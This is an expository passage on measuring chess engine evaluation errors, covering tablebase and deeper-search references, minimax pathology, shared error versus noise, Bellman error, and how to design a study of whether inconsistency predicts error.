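The same method works on engines. Haque (2021), a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, compared Leela's moves with exact tablebase results, both for the network alone and for the network with search. Comparing moves is easier than comparing verdicts, because a move either preserves the position's value or doesn't, and nobody has to decide whether a score of 0.3 means a win or a draw. But comparing moves misses some errors. If an engine scores a drawn position at 0.9 and then plays a move that keeps the draw,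 this method doesn't detect the wrong score.

Results from endgames may not carry over to middlegames. With few pieces there are fewer moves to consider, and a search can often reach a checkmate or a simple known draw instead of relying on the network's estimate. The networks may also have learned from the answers, since a contributor to the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* (2026) notes that their training included tablebase data. In the same thread, Jouni Uski reports that Stockfish with six-piece tables scored 1.26 Elo points higher than Stockfish without them in a match of 50,000 fast games, with a margin of error of 1.46. Stockfish evidently handles most of these endings well enough without the tables, so a tester who samples them may find few errors to relate to the gaps.

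### Using a longer search as the judge

In a middlegame with 25 pieces, the most obvious reference is the same engine searching much deeper. The extra depth helps because it catches losses of material just beyond the shallower search's reach. *Research Re* (2024), a work on game-tree search, cites several studies that found a strong correlation between search depth and playing strength.

In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) measured how much a deeper search changes Stockfish's ranking of moves. The program *Matilda* predicts strong human players' moves using Stockfish's scores for up to 16 candidate moves in each position. Carlson had Stockfish score the candidates in 89,692 positions from fast online games by very highly rated players, first at depth 14 and then at depth 21. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.869, where 1 would mean the same order. The top candidate was the same in 67.8% of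 positions.

The depth-21 search preferred a different move from the depth-14 search in about a third of cases. Not all of these depth-14 choices were necessarily errors, because many positions have several moves of nearly equal value, and a tiny change in score can reorder them. Depth 21 could also be wrong when the two disagreed. In a timed sample of 300 positions, depth 21 took about 15 times as long as depth 14.

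Researchers often accept a fixed search depth as good enough. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) judged moves by how many centipawns they lost according to Stockfish 17.1 at depth 30. They call this a heuristic measure that is robust when averaged over many positions. That is suitable for comparing language models, where errors in individual evaluations can cancel out, but not for checking whether a particular Stockfish verdict is wrong.

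Park was more careful when looking for individual positions that Stockfish 18 scores as equal. The score at depth 28 had to be within 10 centipawns of zero, and the scores at depths 20, 25 and 28 had to be within 50 centipawns of each other. Park deliberately mixed odd and even depths because an engine's scores can swing back and forth depending on which player makes the last move of the search. Of the 1,661 positions that passed, 267 moved outside the 10-centipawn band when Park searched to depth 36, so even a stable score at depth 28 can change with deeper search, though the changes may be small.

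### When searching deeper makes verdicts worse

Around 1980, two researchers found that deeper search can give worse verdicts, an effect called minimax pathology. In Beal's simple mathematical model of minimax search, values passed back from deeper positions were slightly less reliable than direct evaluations, although Beal had expected to show the opposite. Nau found an infinite class of game trees in which deeper search makes decisions increasingly random, as long as the search stops short of the end of the game.

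A small calculation shows how deeper search can raise the error rate. Suppose every position offers two moves, the values of the two resulting positions are independent, and the evaluation function misclassifies 10% of wins as losses and 10% of losses as wins. A position is lost if both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. A search of one half-move identifies such a loss only if the evaluation function classifies both resulting positions correctly, so it fails 19% of the time. It misses a win 9% of the time if exactly one move wins, and 1% of the time if both do. If 38% of positions are lost for the player to move, which is the share that stays constant from one half-move to the next, the overall error rate rises from 10% without search to 11.7% after one half-move and 14.1% after two.

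*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) showed that deeper search can lead to worse moves, using a game Judea Pearl had invented for a different purpose. The board is a grid of random ones and zeros. One player cuts it in half vertically and discards a half, the other does the same horizontally, and they continue until one square remains. If that square holds a one, whoever moved last wins. Counting the ones is a sensible evaluation function, and it becomes much more accurate as the board shrinks. Yet looking further ahead lowered the chance of choosing the winning half increasingly often in longer versions of the game.

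Chess mostly escapes this pathology, and researchers have offered two main explanations. Beal and others argued that positions one move apart tend to have similar values. A won position then usually has several winning moves, and the search overlooks the win only if it misjudges all of them. Nau found that strong similarity of this kind could remove the pathology. Pearl doubted that chess has enough of it, since a single bad move can ruin almost any position. He instead credited early endings, because a search through a real game keeps reaching checkmates and other decisive results whose values are certain. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013), a 1985 paper posted later, supports Pearl's view. A program that could recognise wins only at the very end of the game showed the pathology, and one that could recognise them at various earlier stages did not.

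*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) studies the problem in the kind of search Leela uses. It summarises later work by Nau and others, who found the effect strongest when there are many moves to choose from, neighbouring positions have dissimilar values, and the evaluation function can return only a few values. They found that the effect was not widespread in real games but did occur in some parts of chess.

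Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, in *Search Versus Knowledge* (2003), tested the theory in a real endgame with known answers. They took the table for king and rook against king, which gives the number of moves to checkmate in 28,056 positions, and added random noise to every entry. This gave them an evaluation function whose error they knew exactly. Then they searched with it up to 32 half-moves deep and compared the results with the original table. They repeated this with different amounts of noise.

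After the search, the typical error in the move counts was slightly smaller, unchanged or larger with moderate noise, and always larger with heavy noise. The search also tended to make the counts too low. White wants to mate quickly, so the search picks the smallest of several noisy counts, which is often one that the noise has lowered. For example, if two moves both lead to mate in exactly 10, and the noise adds or subtracts 1 with equal chance, the smaller count is 9 three times out of four. It averages 9.5, even though the noise itself averages zero. Black's choice of the largest count doesn't cancel this out, because Black chooses among counts that are already too low.

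When Sadikov and colleagues subtracted the average bias, the remaining error fell sharply with search depth, at least when the initial noise was moderate. White's play also improved, up to a point. The bias shifts the scores of all the moves in a position by roughly the same amount, so it hardly affects which move ranks highest. Sadikov and colleagues returned to the subject in *Bias and pathology in minimax search* (2005).

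The noise in this experiment was unrelated to the position, unlike a trained network's errors, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about Stockfish or Leela. But the difference between an engine's moves and its scores matters for any test of verdicts, because the evidence that deeper search works comes mainly from better play, and an engine can play better without its scores becoming more accurate.

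### Errors that both searches share

A longer search by the same engine also uses the same evaluation function. If the network overrates a certain pawn structure, and that structure is still on the board at the end of both searches, both verdicts will be too high. Write t for the right value, c for the error the two searches share, and e for the rest:

short verdict = t + c + e(short)

long verdict = t + c + e(long)

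The difference between the verdicts is e(short) − e(long), because c cancels out. If a drawn position gets 0.5 from the short search and 0.4 from the long one, the tester records an error of 0.1 when the true error is 0.5. Very long searches misjudge some positions. For example, ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* describes an eight-piece ending that the tables show to be won, but an engine shuffles its pieces without finding the win.

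Using a deeper search by the same engine as the right verdict is a particular problem for studying consistency checks. A check cannot detect error shared by two equivalent positions, and the deeper search is likely to miss much of the same error. A strong correlation between the gaps in evaluation across equivalent positions and the differences between shallow and deep evaluations might therefore show only that both are affected by an unfinished search.

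Checking the verdicts with a different engine should help, and Park did this using Leela at 800 nodes per position. Leela's verdict matched Stockfish's on 1,660 of the 1,661 equal positions. That is reassuring, but the two engines aren't fully independent, because Stockfish's developers used a Leela network to rescore their training positions.

### How many games one position needs

If the "right" verdict means the average result between certain players, a tester can estimate it by having them play repeatedly. Each game scores 1, 0 or −1, and the average converges on the expected score as the number of games grows, so the tester only needs to work out how many games are enough.

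Let q be the expected score and d the probability of a draw. The square of a result is 1 for a decisive game and 0 for a draw, so it averages 1 − d, and the variance of a single game is 1 − d − q². The 95% margin of error after N games is

m = 1.96 × √((1 − d − q²) / N)

Solving for N gives the number of games needed. For a balanced position, where q is 0, it comes to this:

| Share of draws | Margin ±0.10 | Margin ±0.05 | Margin ±0.01 |
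|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 384 | 1,537 | 38,416 |
| 50% | 192 | 768 | 19,208 |
| 90% | 38 | 154 | 3,842 |

A high draw rate reduces the number of games needed for a given margin of error, but it also limits how far the expected score can be from 0. If 90% of games are drawn, the expected score must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so a margin of ±0.10 is useless. Engine testers therefore often start games from deliberately unbalanced openings. Uski's match, also reproduced in Ajedrecista's *Tablebase suggestion*, used such openings, and 45% of its games were still drawn.

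Suppose an engine gives 0.10 to a position and 0.15 to its mirror image, and one of them is right. To tell which, the tester has to determine whether the average game result is above or below 0.125, which requires a margin of error of ±0.025. If half the games are drawn, that takes about 3,000 games for a single pair. Even a margin of ±0.05 would take some 300 million games for 400,000 positions. Playing one game from each of many positions takes far fewer games, but it tests whether the engine is calibrated on average and doesn't measure the error in each position.

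The games must also differ from one another. Two deterministic engines play the same game every time they start from the same position, so repeating the game adds no information. The tester has to add some randomness, which makes the players slightly different from the engine under test.

Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) show in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* that rankings based on a few hundred games can be misleading. They had weakened versions of Stockfish 15.1 play 290 games from each of ten first moves for White and ten replies for Black, at three levels of strength. The 95% interval for each win rate was about 11 percentage points wide. In simulations where the openings' true win rates had a standard deviation of 3 points, the opening that came first after 290 games was the true best only 44% of the time. Raising that to 80% took about 5,000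 games per opening.

The players' settings also matter. When Flick and colleagues repeated the experiment with a rewritten program on another computer, draws at the weakest level rose from 1.1% to 18.8%. They had requested the same strength and thinking time, but how much an engine searches in 10 milliseconds depends on the processor. Limiting the number of nodes searched, instead of the time, avoids that problem.

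Self-play also has a weakness that more games can't fix. If Stockfish misses a winning plan in some position, its verdict will be too low, and it will probably miss the plan in the games too, so the results will appear to confirm the verdict.

### What human games add

Human players don't share an engine's blind spots in this way, and Lichess has recorded many of their games. Park used 16.1 million occurrences of the 1,661 equal positions, about 9,700 per position, and compared the results with what the players' ratings predicted. With a draw counted as half a point, White's score typically differed from the prediction by about 2 percentage points, or about 0.04 on the scale from −1 to 1.

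An effect this small could easily be chance. To check, Park randomly split the accounts into two groups and measured every position in each. If the differences were pure noise, the results in one group would not predict those in the other. Among positions in the same opening family, a difference of 1 point in one group went with a difference of 0.69 points in the other. The pattern also appeared in games played eight months later. In 71 positions, the difference was at least 5 points in the same direction in both groups.

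For the average Lichess player, then, a verdict of 0 in these positions is slightly but measurably wrong. It may still be exactly right for perfect play, and nearly right for games between engines. If players who choose a sharp opening handle it better than their ratings suggest, their results will make the position look better than it is, and Park's data can't rule this out. Human results this precise are available only for popular positions, which means openings.

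### The references compared

| Reference | Exactness | Coverage | Cost | Independence from the engine tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablebase | Exact for perfect play, if the fifty-move rule is handled correctly | Up to seven pieces, plus about half of the eight-piece endings that occur in practice | A quick lookup, once someone has built and stored the table | High if the engine has no access to the table, though its network may have trained on tablebase data |
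| Deeper search | Unknown for any one position, but usually an improvement | Any position | About 15 times as much for depth 21 as for depth 14 in Carlson's sample | Low with the same engine, higher with a different one |
| Engine games | A forecast for particular players and settings, with a known margin of error | Any position | About 770 games for a margin of ±0.05 if half are draws | Low if the engine plays itself |
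| Human games | A forecast for the people who choose the position | Popular openings | Low where records exist | High, but the players differ greatly from the engine |

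## What the size of an inconsistency implies about the size of the error

Most positions have no reference verdict, so a tester would like to infer something about the error from the gap between related verdicts alone. Without running an engine, one can prove with algebra that a gap puts a minimum on the error but no maximum. Whether larger gaps go with larger errors depends on how much of the error the related verdicts share.

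### At least half the gap

Suppose an engine gives verdicts a and b to two equivalent positions whose true value is v. The distance from a to b can't be greater than the distance from a to v plus the distance from v to b:

|a − b| ≤ |a − v| + |b − v|

A position and its mirror image have the same true value, so the errors in an engine's two evaluations add up to at least the gap between them. The larger error is therefore at least half the gap. If an engine gives 0.6 to a position and 0.1 to its mirror image, at least one evaluation is off by 0.25 or more. The larger error is exactly 0.25 only if the true value is 0.35, midway between the two.

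If v means the result of perfect play, the minimum is higher. The possible value closest to both verdicts is then 0, a draw, which makes the verdict of 0.6 wrong by 0.6.

The half-gap bound also holds for forced moves, once the tester reverses the sign of the second evaluation. When a tester compares several equivalent positions, the largest error is at least half the difference between the highest and lowest evaluations. Leela's gap was above 0.5 on about 180 of the 200,000 pawnless boards that Fluri and colleagues tested, so its evaluation of at least one version of each of those boards was off by more than 0.25. For the 20% of boards with a gap above 0.05, the bound guarantees only an error of more than 0.025.

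The size of an inconsistency does not set an upper bound on the error. If an engine gives two evaluations of 0.6, they agree exactly, but both are wrong by 1.6 if the player to move is in a lost position, which has a true value of −1.

### Splitting the squared error

An exact formula shows what the gap leaves out. Let m be the average of a and b, and let g be the difference a − b, so that a = m + g/2 and b = m − g/2. The mean squared error of the two verdicts is

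½[(m − v + g/2)² + (m − v − g/2)²]

When the squares are multiplied out, the terms containing (m − v)·g cancel, which leaves

mean squared error = (m − v)² + (a − b)²/4

A tester can calculate the second term without knowing v. The first term is the squared error of the average verdict, and the gap contains no information about it.

A drawn position has the value v = 0. If the engine gives it scores of 0.6 and −0.2, the average is 0.2 and the gap is 0.8, so the mean squared error is 0.2² + (0.8/2)² = 0.20. If the engine gives 0.6 both times, the gap is zero and the pair passes a consistency check at any threshold, but the mean squared error is higher, at 0.36.

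Replacing both verdicts with their average removes the formula's second term and keeps the first, so averaging reduces the squared error by exactly a quarter of the squared gap. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) proved a general version in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*. It covers any model and a very broad class of symmetries, as long as the right answers obey the symmetry and all versions of an input are equally likely to occur. If the right answers don't obey it, averaging can do harm. *Equivariance, Curvature and Symmetry in Functional Covariance Estimation* (2026) applies the same decomposition to a statistical problem and compares the error that averaging removes with the real asymmetry it erases. In chess, averaging the verdicts on a position and its left-right reflection would erase a real difference while a player can still castle.

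The shares that Fluri and colleagues report for each threshold limit the gap term for Leela's colour swaps to about 0.0007 on average, even if every gap below 0.05 is counted as 0.05. That is equivalent to verdicts typically off by 0.026. The colour-swap results would look the same whether Leela's actual error on these middlegames was close to that or ten times as large.

### Shared error and noise

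The model of a short and a long search also works for two equivalent verdicts, and it shows when gaps are informative:

a = v + c + e₁

b = v + c + e₂

As before, c is the shared error. The noise terms, e₁ and e₂, are the part of each error that depends on which version of the board the engine receives. Even a deterministic engine has some of this noise. The gap is |e₁ − e₂|, because v and c cancel.

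If the noise terms are independent, average zero and have variance s², the squared gap between two verdicts averages 2s², while the squared error of a verdict with shared error c averages c² + s². Half the mean squared gap therefore estimates the noise variance but leaves out c². For example, if engine A has a shared error of 0.20 and a noise standard deviation of 0.05, and engine B has a shared error of 0.05 and a noise standard deviation of 0.15, A's gaps are typically a third the size of B's. But A's mean squared error is 0.0425 and B's is 0.025, so A is less accurate even though it is more consistent.

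Ranking by gaps still works if the shared error is about the same size everywhere, because it then adds the same amount to each total. It also works if shared error and noise grow together, perhaps because hard positions increase both, though the gap then understates the error. The ranking fails only when the case with less noise has enough extra shared error to outweigh the difference in noise. This is less of a risk when a tester compares one engine at two search budgets, since both searches use the same network, than when the tester compares engines of different designs.

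Even without shared error, a single gap is a poor guide to the error in a single position. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, which is large, the gap between e₁ and e₂ is still below 0.05 about one time in seven. If the noise is also equally strong in all positions, the correlation between the squared gap and the squared error of one verdict is only 0.5. The correlation is higher if some positions are much noisier than others, but never above two-thirds. Shared error lowers it, from 0.5 to 0.25 if c varies between positions as much as the noise does and independently of it. Comparing all eight versions of a pawnless board gives a much better estimate of the noise than comparing one pair, but doesn't reveal c.

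Independence is also a strong assumption. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had seven language models judge each of 250 items repeatedly. A model's repeated judgements of the same item were strongly correlated in every setting, so they provided much less new evidence than the same number of independent judgements would have.

Comparing two different engines can expose some of the error that all of one engine's verdicts share. If the engines' shared errors are c₁ and c₂, the difference between their verdicts contains c₁ − c₂, so only the part common to both engines cancels. Evidence from language models suggests that this kind of comparison helps. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) measured how unlikely one model's answer is according to a second model. This predicted wrong answers better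 than the first model's own uncertainty did, and it is meant to catch cases where the first model is confident but wrong.

But different models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of language models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If chess engines behave the same way, a second engine will repeat a growing share of the first one's mistakes as engines improve.

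### Small changes along a line of play

The recommended-move rule differs from the symmetry rules because a game ends. Shared error can't survive to the end, where the result is known. Let w₀ be the first verdict, w₁ the verdict after one half-move, and so on, all from White's point of view so that the signs don't alternate. After N half-moves the game is over and w_N is the result. If both players made only best moves, the true value v was the same throughout and equals w_N. The error of the first verdict is then the sum of the signed changes:

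w₀ − v = (w₀ − w₁) + (w₁ − w₂) + … + (w_{N−1} − w_N)

Each term in brackets is what the recommended-move rule measures at that point, so an error in the first verdict has to produce changes along the line of moves, but none of them has to be large enough to count as a violation. Suppose an engine gives White 1.0 in a drawn position and its verdict then falls evenly to 0 over 50 half-moves. Each change is 0.02, so the engine passes a test with a threshold of 0.05 at every move, even though its first verdict was wrong by a full point.

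Over a line of N half-moves, an error of size E guarantees only that some change in the evaluation is at least E/N. With a threshold of 0.05, an error of 1.0 is certain to cause a violation only if the line is shorter than 20 half-moves. Over 50 half-moves, even the largest possible error, evaluating a lost position as won, can be spread across changes of 0.04 each, which are below the threshold. A lower threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because the legitimate drift described by Fluri and colleagues is also of the order of 1/N, or 0.02 here, so a single change of that size could come from either drift or error.

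The changes add up to the first verdict minus the result, so summing them is no shortcut. If the tester stops early, after k half-moves, the total is w₀ − w_k, which is the error at the start minus the error at the stopping point. A mistake that affects both verdicts equally cancels out, as it does between mirrored boards. The tester can safely stop once the line reaches a tablebase position, because the tablebase value can replace w_k.

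The sum can also misstate the error if the moves played are not the best ones. Suppose an engine overlooks a win, gives the position 0 and plays both sides to a draw with verdicts of 0 throughout. Every change is zero, so the total is zero, but the right verdict was 1. To rule this out, a tester has to check the moves the engine rejected as well. *CC-AOS* (2026), which deals with deciding when to stop a costly process, proves a bound that allows for such choices. If the final values are exact, the error with h steps left is at most the sum of the largest inconsistencies at each step. Finding the largest inconsistency at a step means checking every possible situation at that step, which in chess is far more positions than anyone could check.

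### Bellman error and value error

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn how to act from rewards, have studied the same problem in detail. A value function estimates the total future reward from taking an action in a given situation and then following a given policy. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, under which the value now equals the next reward plus γ times the value at the next step. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so distant rewards count for less. The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides of the equation, and the value error is the difference between the estimate and the true value. Chess has no discount and no reward until the game ends, so for a fixed way of playing, the Bellman equation becomes the rule that a verdict should stay the same after a recommended move.

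Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) asked in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* whether a small Bellman error indicates a small value error. If Δ is the value error now and Δ′ the expected value error at the next step, the Bellman error is

ε = Δ − γΔ′

Value errors in the same direction largely cancel in the Bellman error. With γ = 0.99, a function that is too high by 1 everywhere has a Bellman error of 0.01, while one that is randomly too high or too low by 1 has an average Bellman error of 1, even though their value errors are equally large. Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that for any task one can construct two functions where the one with the smaller Bellman error has the larger value error, by an arbitrarily wide margin.

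Their main theorem says that the value error is the discounted sum of the Bellman errors still to come:

Δ = ε₀ + γε₁ + γ²ε₂ + …

averaged over the situations to which the policy can lead. Without the discount and with a fixed end, this is the sum along a line of play. From it they derive limits on the average value error. If the average absolute Bellman error is C, the average value error lies between C/(1 + γ) and C/(1 − γ). For C = 1 and γ = 0.99, that is anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. The lower limit is essentially the half-gap bound again. The upper limit is so loose because a hundred steps' worth of small errors can add up, as 50 half-moves' worth did in the chess example.

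If the data omit even one step that the policy could reach, some function has zero Bellman error on all the data and still has the wrong values. In the simplest example, one situation leads to another, and both are truly worth 0. If the data contain only the step between them, a function can give the first any value C and the second C/γ, and its Bellman error on that step will be zero.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots. Bellman residual minimisation trains a function to make the Bellman error itself small. Fitted Q-evaluation trains it to match the reward plus an earlier, frozen copy's estimate of the next value. The Monte Carlo method trains it on the total rewards that actually followed. With a million steps recorded from the policy under evaluation, Bellman residual minimisation had the lowest Bellman error and usually the highest value error. A smaller experiment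 used one run of 1,000 steps with a robot called HalfCheetah, so no data were missing:

| Training method | Average Bellman error | Average value error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman residual minimisation | 0.41 | 23.39 | 57 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.76 | 8.89 | 12 |
| Monte Carlo | 2.76 | 2.75 | 1 |

Ranking these value functions by consistency would reverse their order of accuracy. The mismatch was more extreme when the data came from a noisier policy than the one being evaluated. On the Humanoid robot with the most noise, Bellman residual minimisation had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07 and a value error of 63% of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation had a mean squared Bellman error of 484 and a value error of 10%.

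The two errors correlate under narrower conditions. When Fujimoto and colleagues compared only functions trained by Bellman residual minimisation, and measured both errors on steps from the policy under evaluation, the correlation was between 0.74 and 0.99 on all five robots. For fitted Q-evaluation, it was between 0.72 and 0.81 on four robots and 0.11 on the fifth. They suggest that functions trained the same way have similar biases, which corresponds to a shared error of roughly constant size. But on steps from a slightly noisy policy, the correlation for Bellman residual minimisation was negative on every robot, from −0.46 to −0.83.

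*Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues, 2023) defends the Bellman error, arguing that it can identify a good value function if the tester estimates it accurately, the data cover all relevant situations, and at least one candidate has a very low Bellman error. On four Atari games, the paper's improved estimate of the error selected better policies than the usual estimate. On Breakout, its top choices scored 81%, compared with 64% for the usual estimate, on a scale from the worst possible selection (0%) to the best (100%). However, in a small artificial task where every candidate had a high Bellman error, the candidate with the lowest error earned a return of 0.185, while the best candidate earned 0.953.

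A chess tester can get the accurate estimate with little effort, because a move always leads to the same position. The other conditions are harder to meet. Positions should come from play like the engine's own, and the verdicts must be nearly consistent before small differences between them mean much. Developers could also shrink a network's gaps without making it more accurate by training it to keep its verdicts steady from move to move, as happened with Bellman residual minimisation.

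### When disagreement equals error

In one well-studied case, disagreement matches error closely. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers on the same pictures with different random starting points or a different order of examples. They counted how often the two networks in a pair labelled new pictures differently, which can be done without knowing the correct labels. If each network is wrong on a share ε of the pictures, the disagreement could be anywhere from 0, when they make identical mistakes, to 2ε, when their mistakes never overlap. It was close to ε. For one set of networks that differed only in their starting points, the average error was 33.7% and the average disagreement was 30.7%.

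Jiang and colleagues proved that the rate at which two networks disagree equals their error rate on average if the ensemble, meaning all the networks that the training method could produce, is calibrated. The case of two labels, cat and dog, shows why. If a share q of the networks would call a picture a cat and the rest would call it a dog, two randomly chosen networks disagree about it with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). Calibration means that a share q of all such pictures really are cats. A random network is wrong about a cat with probability 1 − q and about a dog with probability q, so its error rate on these pictures is also q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q. For q = 0.8, both rates are 32%.

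The disagreement rate equals the error rate on average over many pictures, but not on each one. On some pictures the networks disagree more than they err, and on others they agree on the wrong label. *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) restates the theorem in terms of shared error and noise. Under calibration, the disagreement equals the variance between networks (the noise), and the error rate equals half the total squared error. Because disagreement and error rate are equal, the noise makes up half the total. The other half is the squared error of the ensemble's average, which is the shared error. Measuring the noise therefore also measures the shared error, on average.

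Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that this is circular, because checking whether an ensemble is calibrated on new data requires the correct labels, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think calibration is a fair assumption when the new data resemble the training data. Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 networks and found that calibration got worse as disagreement rose, even on familiar kinds of pictures, and was worse overall on unfamiliar ones. The error rate still rose almost in a straight line with disagreement, a pattern the calibration theorem doesn't fully explain.

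Comparing two evaluations from one chess engine is very different from comparing two separately trained networks. A network that receives identical input for both colours always gives the same evaluation after a colour swap, and an ensemble whose members always agree is calibrated only if they are always right. A tester could match the theorem's setting more closely by training several networks from different initial weights and comparing their predictions of win, draw or loss. Positions from ordinary games would suit this test best, because calibration is least safe to assume on positions as unusual as the random pawnless ones.

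## Designing a test of whether inconsistency predicts error

Testing whether large gaps go with large errors in a real engine requires measuring both on the same positions, because algebra alone can't provide the answer. No one seems to have published a complete study of this kind for a chess engine, although all the parts exist and the computing would be modest.

### The procedure

Suppose a tester wants to know whether violations of the recommended-move rule point to errors in Leela's verdicts at 400 nodes. The study could go like this:

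1. Fix the engine version, network, search budget, rule and violation threshold. Write down what will count as an error and which comparison will decide the question.
2. Draw positions at random from games like those in which people will use the engine, at most one per game, before running the engine on any of them.
3. Compute the gap for every position and keep all the results.
4. Set aside the violations. Then choose two comparison groups: a random sample of all the positions, and matched controls, which pass the check but resemble the violating positions in material, verdict and number of legal moves.
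5. Obtain reference verdicts for every group by the same method.
6. Compare how often, and by how much, the engine is wrong in each group.

The first step matters because four rules, six thresholds and several budgets give a tester dozens of chances to find a correlation by luck. Flick and colleagues warn in their study of openings that correcting for multiple tests reduces false positives but doesn't turn a comparison chosen after looking at the data into a confirmation. The budget alone can decide whether a position counts as inconsistent. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) shows a position from a Magnus Carlsen game in which Stockfish 15 gave White an advantage of 66 centipawns at depth 20, but gave the same player 217 after the colours were swapped. At depths 19 and 21, the same pair of positions passed the check.

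Dropping awkward results in the third step can be just as misleading. *Beyond Accuracy* averaged each language model's gaps over only the pairs where both answers were ordinary scores. For rotated boards, that left 366 of 500 pairs for GPT-5.1 but only 32 for DeepSeek Chat, which often reported a forced mate where there was none. GPT-5.1 had the largest average gap, mainly because its failures stayed in the average. A chess engine that reports "mate in seven" instead of centipawns creates a milder version of the problem, and the tester should convert such results to 1 or −1 and keep them.

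*Beyond Accuracy* also filtered most of its transformed pairs, keeping a pair only if Stockfish gave both positions nearly the same evaluation. This is reasonable for testing language models, but in a study of Stockfish it would remove the consistency violations being studied.

### Wrong numbers, wrong moves and changed results

An engine can score a position wrongly, recommend an inferior move, or recommend a move that changes the result of the game under perfect play. These errors often occur separately. *On the Road to Perfection* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) describes an endgame in which one queen move wins and another only draws. Leela's network scored the position at 0.35 after the winning move and 0.01 after the drawing move. With perfect play a win scores 1, so the first score was off by 0.65, but it was high enough for the search to pick the right move.

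In another endgame, the network rated a king move that only draws at 0.91 and one that wins at 0.85. The position is won, so 0.91 is nearly right as an evaluation of the position, but playing the higher-rated move would give up the win. Leela switched to a winning move only after about 12,000 search steps.

*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) tested AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose design Leela follows, on tic-tac-toe, a game small enough to check every legal position. It found the same split. In many positions, the program's preferred move won the game while its value estimate predicted a loss.

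A gap might predict one kind of error and not the others, so the tester should report wrong numbers, wrong moves and changed results separately. Wrong numbers matter most to someone who compares openings by the engine's evaluations, while wrong moves matter most to someone who plays what the engine recommends. Only a tablebase can establish with certainty that a move changes the result, but it can't show that one drawing move is worse than another.

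### What to count

The counts in this table are invented. A violation is a gap above 0.1, and a verdict is wrong if it is off by more than 0.25.

| Invented counts | Wrong verdict | Acceptable verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| No violation | 320 | 9,480 | 9,800 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Of the 200 violations, 80 are errors, or 40%. Statisticians call this share precision, and it helps a user judge how seriously to take a warning. The check catches 80 of the 400 errors, or 20%, a share known as recall. The base rate of error is 400 in 10,000, or 4%, so an error is ten times as likely where the check finds a violation as it is overall.

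Rank correlation uses the sizes of the gaps and errors instead of cut-offs. The tester ranks the positions by gap and by error, and the correlation between the two rankings is 1 if they match and about 0 if they are unrelated. For the table, where the only ranks are "yes" and "no", the correlation is 0.26. It is low despite the tenfold increase in the same data because most errors occur without a violation and most violations are not errors.

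For symmetry rules, the half-gap bound guarantees a minimum precision. If the verdicts on two mirrored boards differ by more than 0.5, a tester who picks one of them at random will find an error of more than 0.25 at least half the time. The tester would therefore learn nothing about the engine from 50% precision at these thresholds. A harder test is whether the gap predicts the error of the two verdicts' average, because the bound guarantees nothing about that error.

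### How many violations are enough

The rates that Fluri and colleagues published for Leela show how precise such a study could be. If half of the roughly 120 recommended-move gaps above 0.5 turn out to be errors, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 120) ≈ 0.09

so the true share is probably between 41% and 59%. Other rules and budgets would give very different numbers of cases:

| Rule and budget | Gap above | Published rate | Cases in 400,000 | Margin for a share of one half |
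|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move, 400 nodes | 0.5 | 0.03% | 120 | ±9 points |
| Recommended move, 400 nodes | 0.25 | 0.2% | 800 | ±3.5 points |
| Colour swap, 400 nodes | 0.25 | 0.01% | 40 | ±15 points |
| Recommended move, 1 node | 0.5 | 3.2% | 12,800 | ±0.9 points |

The case numbers are approximate because the published rates are rounded. With 120 cases, a tester could easily distinguish a precision of 50% from a base rate of 5%. Distinguishing it from another warning sign's precision of 60% would be much harder, because with 120 separate cases for each sign, the margin of error on the difference is about 12.5 percentage points.

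Rare violations also can't reveal many errors, even if every violation marks one. If 2% of Leela's verdicts on 400,000 positions were wrong by the tester's definition, there would be 8,000 errors, and 120 violations could reveal at most 1.5% of them.

The tester needs the random sample to estimate the share caught, because matched controls resemble the violating positions and don't show how common errors are overall. That sample should be fairly large. If 20 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong, the base rate could still be anywhere from about 1.1% to 2.9%. Searching 1,120 positions to a million nodes each for the reference verdicts would take only about 16 hours at 20,000 nodes per second, the speed that Monroe and colleagues measured for an older Leela network.

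### Difficult positions

Positions that are hard for an engine probably produce both larger gaps and larger errors. Difficulty can vary widely. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) compared the engines' moves with tablebases when each engine used its network without search. Stockfish's move changed the result in 0.11% of won positions with a queen against a bishop, and in 9.6% of drawn positions with a queen against a rook.

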